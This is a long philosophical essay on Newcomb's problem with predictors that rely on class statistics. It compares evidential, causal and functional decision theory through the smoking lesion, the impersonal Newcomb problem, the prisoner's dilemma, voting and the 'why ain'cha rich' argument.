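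Earlier results could show whether an agent that considers itself atypical should expect the predictor to be less accurate about it. Suppose that 500 earlier participants, half of them one-boxers, had said beforehand that they were atypical. If the predictor was right about 70% of each kind of chooser among them, as it was with everybody else, their claim made no difference, and the next person to make it has no reason to expect otherwise. If it was right about only half of each kind, *J* was zero for people who make the claim, and the next person to make it can reasonably disregard the prediction. Without such results, an agent has to judge for itself whether its case is an exception, as experts do with broken legs, and experts seem to find too many exceptions.

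The predictor can make an agent's claim to be atypical harder to justify by keeping its classes secret or by using narrower ones. A former intelligence officer is unusual among philosophy students but not among philosophy students who used to be intelligence officers. Ahmed goes further and makes typicality part of the problem, stipulating that nobody who faces it has evidence that relevantly distinguishes them from everyone else who does. In a real experiment, participants would have to be persuaded that this was true.

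### Knowing one's own inclination

An agent may know how it is inclined to choose. Neal describes a population in which half the people take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the halves apart and forecasts the likelier choice for each is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, which gives a *J* of 0.6. But someone who has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8 can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing. If their random draw then comes out as two boxes, that result gives them no reason to think the opaque box is empty.

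Philosophers have used a similar idea to defend EDT in the smoking lesion problem. In Ahmed's version, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking doesn't cause cancer in her world, but a lesion tends to cause both. Whether or not someone has the lesion, smoking makes cancer no more likely. Susan enjoys smoking, but she cares much more about avoiding cancer. Ahmed thinks she clearly should smoke, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees. Yet EDT seems to advise against it, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

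*Egan and Agents* discusses a gentler case by the philosopher Huw Price. A man called Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. He learns that an early stage of a migraine causes the craving for chocolate, and that eating chocolate doesn't cause migraines. Giving up chocolate would make him more optimistic about avoiding migraines without preventing them. The philosopher David Lewis called this the "useless policy of managing the news".

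The reply on behalf of EDT is known as the tickle defence. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving (the "tickle"), Susan can notice the craving before she decides. Suppose that the numbers for 1,000 people are as follows:

| | Smokers | Have the lesion | Non-smokers | Have the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel a craving | 180 | 120 (67%) | 60 | 40 (67%) |
| Feel no craving | 38 | 2 (5%) | 722 | 38 (5%) |
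| Everyone | 218 | 122 (56%) | 782 | 78 (10%) |

Smokers as a whole are more than five times as likely as non-smokers to have the lesion. But if Susan feels the craving, her probability of having it is 67% whether or not she smokes. The craving is already evidence of the lesion and smoking adds none, so under EDT she should smoke. Similarly, if someone facing a class-based predictor already knows their class, their choice gives them no further evidence about the prediction.

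Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains how Eells and Richard Jeffrey extended the defence to Newcomb's problem in the early 1980s. The agent in that problem feels no literal tickle, but Eells argued that something in the agent must have allowed the predictor to foresee the choice. In a rational agent, he argued, this must affect the choice through beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about this common cause from its choice. Jeffrey, who founded modern EDT, gave a version that doesn't require a common cause. He held that people act on the preferences they have at the end of deliberation, and that someone who knows those preferences learns nothing further from the act. In either version, EDT recommends taking both boxes.

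### Causes the agent cannot notice

Neal finds the defence "perhaps too clever". He suspects that people approve of Susan's smoking because they think about causes, and that the craving is an afterthought to keep causes out of the theory. That may well be how people reach the verdict, but it doesn't make the probabilities in the table wrong. Ahmed's reservation is that a woman who can feel the craving isn't in a real smoking lesion case, since the two theories then agree about what she should do.

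Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent who knows their own mind. He objected that a decision theory should also cover people who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong their desires are until they act. In the table, a smoker who failed to notice her craving could rely only on the bottom row. Huttegger answers that any theory looks bad when people can't carry it out, and that CDT is also demanding, because people have to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. This reply is fair for comparing the two theories at their best, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether their own choice is evidence about a forecast, because that depends on what they have noticed.

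Brian Skyrms found a difficulty even for agents with good self-knowledge. In his 1982 model, an agent repeatedly estimates how likely it is to take both boxes, then raises the probability of whichever option currently has the higher expected value under EDT. Skyrms assumed, in the spirit of Eells and Jeffrey, that the choice loses its value as evidence as the agent becomes certain of what it will do.

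Suppose *p* is the agent's probability of taking both boxes and *J*, as the agent sees it, is 3.2 × *p* × (1 − *p*). *J* is 0.8 when the agent is undecided and zero when it is certain. An undecided agent moves towards one-boxing, so *J* falls. When the agent is about 99.97% sure of taking one box, *J* reaches 0.001 and the two options look equally good. If it became any surer, two-boxing would look better and it would move back. It stops just short of certainty about one-boxing, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms put it. Only an agent that starts out almost certain of two-boxing ends up choosing it for sure.

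Huttegger thinks the agent in this model stops deliberating too early. Its options look equally good at that point, but its choice is still evidence about the box, so it has more to learn about itself. In his own model, *J* keeps shrinking for as long as the agent deliberates, however sure it is of its choice. The agent may lean towards taking one box for a while, but it eventually becomes certain that it will take both. For this to happen, *J* only has to fall below the threshold, not reach zero.

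Huttegger assumes in his model that *J* falls steadily, but he doesn't claim that it always does. The assumption can fail if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent itself does. He doesn't consider this belief irrational, but says that an agent who holds it does not regard itself as acting "with integrity", by which he means choosing purely on the basis of its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it considers correct. Viger and colleagues assume this kind of predictor, so the tickle defence gives them no reason to take both boxes.

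Whether a class-based predictor has this sort of advantage depends on which features it uses. A philosophy course may make people take both boxes by teaching them the arguments, and someone who has taken one can notice which arguments persuade them. A gene variant might affect how soon a person tires of an argument, or which decision rule they find convincing, without producing any desire they could detect. Ahmed suggested that the people in Shafir and Tversky's experiment thought the program had identified the cause of their initial inclinations. In that case, they could have noticed those inclinations themselves and, under EDT, taken both boxes. Neal agrees that this would follow but sees little reason to think they believed this about the program. Most people probably don't know what several dozen answers about the Prisoner's Dilemma would reveal about them.

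## An agent's own choice as evidence about its class

The simplest class-based predictor puts everyone in the same class. It finds out whether most people in some population take one box or both, and predicts that choice for every participant. It is right about everyone who makes the more common choice and wrong about everyone else, so its *J* is zero. But if a participant doesn't know which choice is more common, their own choice is still evidence of which one is, because any given person is more likely to make the common choice.

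### The impersonal Newcomb problem

Neal calls this the impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor tells participants a number *R* between 0.5 and 1 and convinces them that *q*, the share of the population who take one box, is either *R* or 1 − *R*. It fills everyone's opaque box if *q* is above 0.5 and leaves them all empty if *q* is below 0.5. If *R* is 0.8, either 80% of people take one box and all the opaque boxes are full, or 20% do and all of them are empty.

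Suppose a participant considers the two cases equally likely and sees themselves as typical of the population. They should then expect to take one box with probability 80% in the first case and 20% in the second. Out of 1,000 imaginary participants, 500 in each case, 400 take one box in the first case and 100 in the second. So 400 of the 500 one-boxers, or 80%, have a full box. Likewise, 400 of the 500 two-boxers have an empty one.

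For any *R*, Bayes' rule gives

P(*q* = *R* | one box) = 0.5*R* / (0.5*R* + 0.5(1 − *R*)) = *R*

The numerator is the probability that *q* is *R* and the participant takes one box. The denominator is the total probability of taking one box, which also includes the case where *q* is 1 − *R*. For two boxes, the calculation is

P(*q* = 1 − *R* | two boxes) = 0.5*R* / (0.5*R* + 0.5(1 − *R*)) = *R*

because someone in a population with a one-boxing rate of 1 − *R* takes both boxes with probability *R*. Whatever the participant chooses, they should believe with probability *R* that the forecast matches their choice.

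As the participant sees it, *J* is therefore 2*R* − 1, or 0.6 when *R* is 0.8. Their expected payoff is $800,000 if they take one box and $201,000 if they take both, so EDT recommends taking one box, while CDT still recommends taking both.

The match with *R* depends on the two cases starting out equally likely. A participant who is 90% sure that most people take both boxes should put the probability that the opaque box is full at 31% if they take it alone and 3% if they take both. The forecast no longer matches each choice with probability 0.8, but *J* is 0.28, so EDT still recommends taking one box.

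The participant knows that their class is everyone and that the forecast follows the majority. They don't know what the forecast is, so their choice is still evidence.

Unlike in the usual Newcomb problem, either everyone in a population finds the million or no one does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers from the same population. A participant's choice is still evidence about which kind of population they are in. If half of many populations had a one-boxing rate of 80% and the other half had a rate of 20%, an observer who pooled them would find that 80% of one-boxers got the million, compared with only 20% of two-boxers.

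To stage the problem, the predictor could find a suitable *R* by the same trial and error as in Neal's plan for the standard problem. The predictor also needs a population whose habits participants know little about. Philosophy students or a group of classmates who all know each other would be poor choices. Neal suggests Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the last week.

He also asks what could link a participant's choice with other people's if the population were all the adults of Toronto. Perhaps the climate affects how people there think. Long-established families may share genes that influence reasoning, or many residents may have read the same book. A participant can't list all such influences and doesn't need to. Taking one box is a clue to what influences all Torontonians, though it doesn't make the others take one box.

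### When the rate could be anything

People will rarely know that the one-boxing rate is one of two values, so a uniform prior over every rate from 0% to 100% is a more natural starting point. This prior is the beta distribution Beta(1, 1), which has a mean of 1/2. Observing a one-boxer adds 1 to the first number, and observing a two-boxer adds 1 to the second. The mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two. So a participant who takes one box should expect a rate of 2/3, and one who takes both should expect 1/3.

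Other people's choices count in the same way. After seeing *n* of them, *k* of which were for one box, the participant has the distribution Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1). Their own choice then changes the expected rate to

(*k* + 2)/(*n* + 3) if they take one box, or (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 3) if they take both

The gap between the two is 1/(*n* + 3), whatever *k* is.

Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability *q*. It could do this without knowing *q* by picking a random person from the population whose choice the participant has not seen, and forecasting that the participant will do the same. The chance of finding the million is then the expected value of *q*, so *J* equals the gap. The gap is 1/3 for a participant who has seen nobody else choose and about 0.0097 for one who has seen 100 people. At *n* = 997 it falls to 0.001, the threshold with the usual prizes, and after any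 further observation, taking both boxes is better under EDT. With prizes of $1 and $3, as in Naito and Shirado's experiments, the threshold is 1/3, so even a participant who has seen nobody else choose would be indifferent.

For a predictor that follows the majority, *J* depends on how much the participant's choice changes the probability that *q* is above one half. Starting from a uniform prior, this probability is 0.75 after taking one box and 0.25 after taking both, so *J* is 0.5. After *n* observed choices with *k* one-boxers, *J* equals the probability of getting exactly *k* + 1 heads in *n* + 2 tosses of a fair coin.

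| Earlier choices the participant has seen | *J* if the forecast copies one random person | *J* if the forecast follows the majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 7 of 10 took one box | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| 50 of 100 took one box | 0.0097 | 0.079 |
| 60 of 100 took one box | 0.0097 | 0.011 |
| 70 of 100 took one box | 0.0097 | 0.00003 |

A participant who has seen 70 one-boxers in 100 is more than 99.99% sure that most people take one box, and so that the opaque box is full. One more choice barely changes that confidence, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. If the 100 were evenly split, it would be unclear which choice most people make, and one more choice would still be useful evidence. *J* would not fall to 0.001 until the participant had seen more than 600,000 evenly split choices.

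The uniform prior is only one possible starting point. If the participant's uncertainty about the rate has mean *m* and variance *v*, their own choice creates a gap of

*v* / (*m*(1 − *m*))

between the two expected rates. For the uniform prior, *v* is 1/12 and *m* is 1/2, which again gives 1/3. If the participant knows the rate exactly, *v* is zero and so is the gap.

The variance in this formula measures the participant's uncertainty, not the predictor's. For the participant, *J* is the same whether the predictor has counted the whole population and forecasts one-boxing with probability *q*, or has asked a single passer-by. The predictor's knowledge can still affect *J*, which is 0.5 if the predictor follows a known majority and 1/3 if it copies a passer-by. But if the predictor published its records, the choice would no longer be evidence for anyone who had read them.

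### Guessing what other people do

Psychologists once regarded this kind of inference as a mistake. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) reported four studies in which people tended to think their own responses were relatively common. In one, researchers asked students to walk around the Stanford campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Repent" or "Eat at Joe's". Those who agreed gave higher estimates of how many others would agree than those who refused. The two groups' average estimates could not both be right, which seemed to show that at least one group was reasoning badly.

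In 1989 Robyn Dawes, the psychologist who had defended formulas with equal weights, argued that the students might be reasoning well. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, set out his argument with an urn of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. Starting from a uniform prior, someone who has drawn *k* blue chips in *n* draws should expect the share of blue chips to be (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 2/3 after a single blue chip. A person's own choice is a sample of one, like that single chip. Two people who chose differently have different samples, so it can be reasonable for both to expect most people to choose as they did, even though one of them will be in the minority. Dawes also thought that the effect in earlier studies was about as large as this calculation allows.

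Krueger and Clement found that people's own answers are informative about other people's. They asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements, such as "I like poetry", and what percentage of adults would agree with each. The correlation between a student's estimates and the true percentages across the statements averaged only 0.07. When the researchers controlled for the student's own answers, it fell to about zero. The little that students knew about which statements were more popular therefore seems to have come from their own answers.

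But the students also relied on their own answers too much, even when they were warned about the bias or given immediate feedback on the true percentages. In a second experiment, students learned how one randomly chosen person had answered a question. Statistically, that answer should have counted as much as their own. Their own answer changed their estimates by 21 percentage points, while the other person's changed them by less than 10.

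The third experiment is closer to the table above. Krueger and Clement described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked what share of the Stanford students had agreed. Those who said they would have agreed gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would have refused. The researchers then told all the students to suppose that one, then three and finally 20 randomly met participants had all agreed. With 20 other observations, a student's own choice should change the estimate by 1/23, or about four points, but the gap was still about 15 points. Both the choices and the 20 participants were hypothetical, and some students may have doubted that 20 people in a row would agree to wear the board.

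Another 97 students estimated the share of blue chips in an urn. After one draw of a blue chip, three-quarters of them still answered 50%, although Dawes's rule gives 67%. People who ignore a single draw from an urn but give so much weight to their own choice are probably not applying the rule, even when their answers agree with it.

People can infer more from their own choices than the rule justifies. Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, reports that people who had bought laundry detergent thought 69% of others had too, while non-buyers estimated 29%. The true figure was 42%. The 40-point gap between the two estimates is larger than the 33 points that a uniform prior would justify for someone with no other information. Shoppers also have at least some idea of what other people buy, which should make the gap smaller.

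Dawes's defence therefore covers people who have seen few others choose and who count their own choice once. A participant in the impersonal Newcomb problem who reasoned like the sandwich-board students would overestimate *J*. After 20 observations they might estimate it at 0.15 when it should be 0.04, at least for a predictor that copies one random person.

### The other prisoner as a predictor

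In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's winnings depend on a choice by someone in the same position. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, chooses payoffs that make the resemblance to Newcomb's problem clear. Two prisoners in separate rooms can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. Leaving it is the cooperative choice and corresponds to one-boxing, while the other prisoner corresponds to the predictor.

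Lewis argues that the remaining differences don't matter. Nobody has to make a forecast, and the other prisoner may choose before, during or after the first one's deliberation, as long as neither choice affects the other. One way to predict someone is to put a replica of them in the same situation and see what it does. Another person is a poor replica, but EDT can recommend leaving the $1,000 even when the replica is poor. Lewis shows that it does so when the average of two probabilities exceeds 0.5005: the probability that the prisoners' choices match if the first takes the $1,000, and the probability that they match if the first leaves it. This is the familiar condition that *J* exceeds 0.001, because *J* is twice the average minus 1. Lewis himself would take the $1,000 however alike the prisoners were.

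The figures in the table also apply to a stranger from the same population, because the predictor there copied a random member of that population. Neal does this calculation for two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, with the same payoffs. Alice starts out thinking that cooperating and defecting are equally common among people like her. Under EDT, she should cooperate unless her knowledge of such people is equivalent to about 1,000 observed cases. That agrees with the figure of 997 above, because a uniform prior counts as two cases.

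Neal accepts that EDT and CDT conflict here but denies that this is a standard Newcomb problem, because nobody predicts Alice individually. If Sue is a rough simulation of Alice, she is just as good a simulation of Mary, another embezzler of the same type. He therefore thinks the dilemma is closer to the impersonal problem. This seems right for strangers but less so for identical twins, an example Lewis takes from Nozick, because one twin's choice may be much stronger evidence about the other twin than about people in general. The distinction doesn't affect EDT's calculation, which uses only the agent's own probabilities.

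However, it may affect people's intuitions. In one of Neal's examples, the prediction is correct for 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. *J* is 0.1, so EDT recommends giving up the $1,000 to raise the chance of a million from 10% to 20%. Neal suspects that some supporters of EDT would hesitate to do this in Newcomb's problem but would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with the same probabilities.

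He also considers how cooperators would do in practice. If embezzlers are paired at random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to have a cooperative partner, so cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average. They can do better than defectors only if the embezzlers belong to groups with different cooperation rates and are paired within their own group. Suppose two groups of equal size have cooperation rates of 80% and 20%. A randomly chosen cooperator has a cooperative partner with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and a defector with probability 32%. Cooperators win $680,000 on average and defectors $321,000, although defectors still do $1,000 better within each group. An agent that doesn't know which group it belongs to can treat its own choice as evidence about its group.

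### Voting as a sign of how others will vote

Large elections have the same structure, and some people seem to treat their own vote as a sign of how others will behave. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. In one of two experiments, students read different theories about which voters decide an election. More of them said they would vote when the theory made their own turnout a sign of how many like-minded people would turn out. However, they were only saying what they would do in an imaginary election, which takes none of the effort of voting.

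Neal compares voting with the impersonal Newcomb problem by imagining a referendum that passes only if more than half of all eligible people vote yes. A selfish supporter of the proposal has almost no chance of deciding the result, and voting takes time. But if they don't know what share of people will vote yes and see themselves as typical, their vote raises the probability that the share is above one half, just as taking one box raises the probability that the opaque box is full. The assumption of selfishness matters because people who care about others can have an ordinary causal reason to vote, as Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan showed in 2007. As the electorate grows, the chance of deciding the result shrinks, but the total benefit of a good result grows.

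Past elections give voters a fairly good idea of turnout, which weakens the evidence from their own choice but doesn't remove it. Suppose a woman expects 60% of her party's five million supporters to vote, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. By the formula above, she should expect turnout to be higher by 0.03²/(0.6 × 0.4), or just under 0.4 percentage points, if she votes than if she stays at home. That is nearly 19,000 votes, although she would add only one herself.

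A change to the example makes this reasoning much less attractive. Neal describes a voter who is both tolerant and conscientious. Tolerance inclines people to be liberal and conscientiousness inclines them to be conservative. This voter supports the liberal candidate, and thinks their decision whether to vote is evidence about conscientious people, who approach such decisions differently from everybody else. If 65% of conscientious people are conservative, every 1,000 extra votes from them include 650 for the conservative and only 350 for the liberal. Under EDT, the voter should stay at home because voting would be a sign that the conservative will win, and Neal finds this reasoning bizarre.

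The advice depends on his stipulation that the voter's choice is equally strong evidence about conscientious conservatives and conscientious liberals. If it raised the liberals' expected turnout by more than about 1.9 times (65/35) as much as the conservatives', voting would be good news for the liberal candidate after all. A voter who treats their own choice as evidence therefore also faces the reference class problem of deciding which people it is evidence about.

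## Whether such a correlation should affect the decision

Someone who faces Neal's two-class predictor without knowing their own class is much more likely to find the million if they take one box than if they take both. They also know the box is already full or empty. Three theories of choice are consistent with both facts but differ on which one matters.

CDT recommends taking both boxes however accurate the predictor is. EDT recommends taking one box whenever *J*, given everything the agent knows, is above the threshold. Under the third and more recent theory, functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled. Whether FDT favours taking one box depends on where the predictor's statistics came from.

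### From the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem

Neal defends CDT's answer with a chain of four cases. The first is the ordinary smoking lesion, where nearly everybody agrees that Susan should smoke, because the lesion causes cancer and smoking doesn't.

In the second case, the lesion affects how people decide, not what they want. Everyone enjoys smoking but cares more about avoiding cancer. Everyone also knows that smokers get cancer more often, but that researchers found no difference in cancer rates when they randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain. People with the lesion tend to reason as CDT recommends, so they smoke. People without it tend to abstain, because smoking would be a bad sign. In this world, Susan would have no special craving to notice, so the tickle defence wouldn't apply and EDT would recommend abstaining. Neal thinks she should still smoke.

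Neal compares this with a more ordinary situation, in which a man notices that people he considers rational get cancer more often than people he considers irrational, perhaps because one gene affects both reasoning and health. Neal doesn't think the correlation gives the man a good reason to start making decisions he considers irrational, and wonders whether anyone could coherently try.

The third case is the impersonal Newcomb problem, where everybody gets the same forecast. Many unknown influences, such as shared books and genes, take the place of the lesion. Taking one box is a sign that these influences led most people to do the same, but it doesn't put money in the box. So if Susan should smoke in the second case, a participant here should take both boxes.

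The last case is Newcomb's problem with a class-based predictor. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. A predictor forecasts the residents' choices with 80% accuracy, but the residents don't know whether it uses library records, church membership lists or bowling scores. A resident who takes both boxes should expect the opaque one to be empty, even without knowing what links the choice to the forecast. Neal argues that if the resident knew the link, taking both boxes would clearly be right. Since this is true of every possible link, he concludes that a resident who doesn't know the link should also take both boxes.

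Supporters of EDT would reject the step from the first case to the second. They can agree that Susan should smoke in the first case, because her craving already gives her all the evidence that smoking would. She has no craving in the second case, so that reason doesn't apply. Someone who would abstain there can consistently take one box in the other two cases. The chain should therefore persuade people who think Susan may smoke because smoking is harmless, but it gives committed supporters of EDT little reason to change their minds.

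Some evidentialists have instead denied that the second case is possible. Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, argues that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of its link with cancer. CDT and EDT agree about whether those people should smoke, so the lesion can't be working through their choice of theory. Neal avoids this objection by stipulating that everyone knows about the link. Eells argued that the lesion couldn't change which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that the people in the story may try to be rational and fail. Whichever side is right about Newcomb's problem, he notes, many people who have thought about it for decades must have failed in this way.

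Neal also points out that Ahmed accepts something similar in the prisoner's dilemma, where Ahmed supposes that two players share a way of deliberating whose result neither can foresee. A player who knows her beliefs, her desires and even which way she leans halfway through still doesn't know what she will finally choose, so her choice remains evidence about the other player's. If a shared way of deliberating can produce a correlation that self-knowledge doesn't remove, it is hard to see why a lesion couldn't. The second case does seem possible, though Neal concedes that his story is rather implausible. Its possibility doesn't settle what Susan should do.

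### Paying for information, or to avoid it

The philosopher John Pollock defended two-boxing with a version of Newcomb's problem in which a gene variant makes people's choices predictable. A participant can take a genetic test that reveals their variant, and therefore what is in the opaque box. Pollock claimed everyone would agree that the participant should take both boxes after the test, whatever the result. He concluded that the participant should also take both boxes without the test and shouldn't pay $500 for it.

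Shafir and Tversky relied on a similar idea, the sure-thing principle. If one option is better in every possible state of the world, it is also better when the state is unknown.

Ahmed rejects Pollock's inference. The participant's choice is evidence about the box before the test but not afterwards, so he sees two different problems that can have different answers. In his view, anyone who calls this difference irrelevant because the test reveals nothing new about what the choice causes is assuming what they set out to prove. This seems a fair reply to Pollock, and it also applies to the last step of Neal's chain, which goes from what a resident should do after learning of the link to what they should do before.

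Neal responds by asking whether someone in his second smoking case should pay a small sum to find out if they have the lesion. Under CDT, the test is a waste of money, because they should smoke whatever it shows. EDT seems to recommend paying for the test and then smoking whatever it shows, which Neal calls clearly irrational. An evidentialist could explain that people who follow CDT wouldn't buy the test, so buying it is a sign of not having the lesion. Once the result is known, the evidentialist could add, smoking is no longer a bad sign. This explanation is consistent, but the buyer still pays for a result that won't change what they do next.

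EDT can also recommend paying to remain ignorant. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, describes a version where participants may look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. An agent that follows EDT knows that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, and that the predictor has probably foreseen this. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, it expects $101,000 if it looks and $900,000 if it doesn't, so under EDT it should pay up to $799,000 not to look. Wells acknowledges that agents who pay the fee end up richer on average than agents who follow CDT, even though paying it sounds absurd.

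### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Many one-boxers regard that difference in wealth as their best argument. They ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" According to Wells, Ahmed considers this a strong argument for one-boxing in the standard problem. In the version by Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price, the act that EDT recommends has a better average return than the one CDT recommends.

Ahmed and Price assumed a predictor that is right 95% of the time, but Neal notes that their argument seems to apply equally well at 51%. The averages favour one-boxers at both accuracies, but the difference between a typical one-boxer and a typical two-boxer changes a great deal. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen one-boxer is richer than a randomly chosen two-boxer.

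| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average | One-boxer is the richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 | 26% |
| 70% | $700,000 | $301,000 | 49% |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | 81% |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | 98% |

A one-boxer who asks a two-boxer "why ain'cha rich?" is the richer of the two only if the one-boxer's box was full and the two-boxer's was empty. If the predictor's accuracy is *R*, the probability of this is *R*², which is below one half unless *R* is above about 71%.

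The argument from averages is just as valid at 51% accuracy as at 99%, because EDT ranks acts by average winnings rather than by how often one person beats another. But the question sounds much less convincing at accuracies that a class-based predictor could plausibly reach. Neal adds that accuracy close to 100% would require simulating people's thoughts, and he thinks CDT would then also recommend one box. He therefore doubts that intuitions about a nearly perfect predictor support EDT. The possibility of simulation may explain why some people take one box at 99%, but not why they would do so at 60%.

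Supporters of CDT reply that one-boxers are richer because the predictor gave them better opportunities. Wells illustrates this with a problem he calls Bluecomb. An observer looks at an agent's eyes and puts the million in the opaque box if they seem to be blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and becomes very rich. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and gets $1,000 a month. Blue would get an extra $1,000 each month by taking both boxes. Even EDT recommends taking both here, because the agents know their own eye colour.

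If blue-eyed people were given more money and also tended to take one box, one-boxers would be richer on average, but this wouldn't show that they had chosen well. Wells thinks the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers tend to have whatever property the predictor rewards. A class-based predictor rewards people for belonging to the favoured class.

An evidentialist can accept this explanation and still take one box. Blue already knows his class, but a participant who doesn't know theirs can't compare the two choices within it, and their taking one box is evidence that they belong to the favoured class. Wells objects that recommending the act with the best expected return assumes EDT. But his reply assumes that circumstances outside an agent's control don't bear on whether its decision was rational. By "control" he means causal influence, so an evidentialist need not agree that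 evidence about those circumstances is irrelevant. Average winnings alone can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whose winnings to compare.

### A test with equal opportunities

Wells tries to remove this difficulty with a problem in which everyone has the same chance of a good box. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, which seems pointless. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts which the agent will do and sets a light:

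| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Box contains the cheque | On | Second coin toss decides |
| Box contains the invoice | Second coin toss decides | Off |

The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is always right. If the light is on, a buyer certainly has the cheque and gains $3,000. Someone who takes the box for free has the cheque with probability 2/3 and gains about $2,667 on average. If the light is off, a buyer loses about $3,667 on average and someone who takes the box for free loses $4,000. EDT therefore recommends buying the box whether the light is on or off.

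Before looking, however, an agent that follows EDT would prefer not to buy, because the coin has already determined what is in the box and buying it would only lose the agent $3,000. It knows that it will buy the box if it looks, so it pays the $2,000 instead and takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. An agent that follows CDT looks at the light, ignores it and takes the box for free, gaining $1,000 on average. The same kind of coin filled both agents' boxes, so Wells concludes that this time the richer agent is the more rational one.

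This is a better argument than pointing to the winnings in Newcomb's problem, because no agent is more likely than another to get the cheque. But the evidentialist can still point out that buyers do better on average than those who take the box for free, both among people who see the light on and among people who see it off. Buyers do worse only when the two groups are combined. Neal's two classes showed the reverse pattern, with one-boxers doing worse within each class and better overall. Comparing everyone seems fairer in Wells's problem, because the coin didn't depend on the forecast but the light did, though it is hard to explain why this matters without talking about causes.

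At a price of $3,000, the predictor must also be right at least about 97% of the time for EDT to recommend buying the box, and a class-based predictor probably couldn't be that accurate. If the price were $1,000 and the fee lower still, 70% accuracy would be enough.

### How much the predictor is expected to know

EDT's recommendation depends on how much the predictor's information is likely to reveal. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb’s paradox* (Hoang, 2020) derives an exact condition. It separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions, so the agent can be uncertain about its own choice. Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to taking one box.

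The predictor starts from the same assumptions as the agent and has all of the agent's data, along with some of its own. From these it calculates its own probability of one-boxing and fills the opaque box with that probability. The agent doesn't know this number, but it can say how much it expects the number to vary. If σ² is the variance, then

P(full box | one box) = *p* + σ²/*p*

P(full box | two boxes) = *p* − σ²/(1 − *p*)

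Subtracting the second from the first gives

*J* = σ² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

EDT favours one-boxing when this is above the threshold. The formula has the same form as the one for an agent's evidence about its class, but the variance is in the agent's expectations about the predictor's probability.

Neal's two classes provide an example. Suppose a participant knows how the classes work but not which one they are in, so that *p* is 15%. A predictor that looks up their class will assign them 5% with probability 0.8 and 55% with probability 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.04. A one-boxer has a 41.7% chance of finding the million and a two-boxer has a 10.3% chance, so *J* is 0.31, far above the usual threshold. It was 0.627 when the predictor always forecast the more common choice in each class. If the participant learns their class, they also know the predictor's probability, so the variance and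 *J* fall to zero.

Hoang proves that giving the predictor more data can't reduce the variance. *J* approaches 1 if the agent is sure that the predictor is nearly certain of the choice, one way or the other. The effect of the data depends on how far they might move the predictor's estimate. A ten-year record of everything a participant has eaten would add almost nothing if it left every estimate close to 15%.

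The theorem doesn't cover most class-based predictors, because they don't have all of the agent's data. A predictor might know someone's height, schooling and class base rate. The person might not know the base rate, but has read Nozick and remembers what they thought of him. Hoang expects that one-boxing still looks better the more the predictor knows compared with the agent, but he doesn't prove it. His result also concerns only the expected winnings given each choice, so a causalist can accept every step and still take both boxes.

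### Whether the forecast depends on the agent's procedure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed FDT in 2017 as an alternative to both theories. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a fixed procedure and asks which output would have the best results. If a predictor simulates the agent, the simulation runs the same procedure, so FDT recommends taking one box. In the smoking lesion problem, whether Susan has the lesion doesn't depend on the output of her procedure, so FDT recommends smoking.

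When a predictor relies on class statistics, a correlation alone is not enough reason to take one box. Suppose a predictor uses height, and tall people take one box more often because of something in their upbringing. If nobody in the predictor's records used the agent's procedure, the records would be the same whatever that procedure output, so FDT recommends taking both boxes, even if *J* is 0.9.

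But suppose some of the people in the records used exactly the same procedure as the agent, so they would have chosen differently if its output had been different. Let *s* be their share of the class, and suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing with a probability equal to the class's base rate. If the procedure outputs one-boxing rather than two-boxing, the base rate is higher by *s*, and so is the chance of finding the million. On this simple reading, FDT recommends one-boxing when *s* is above 0.001, given the usual prizes.

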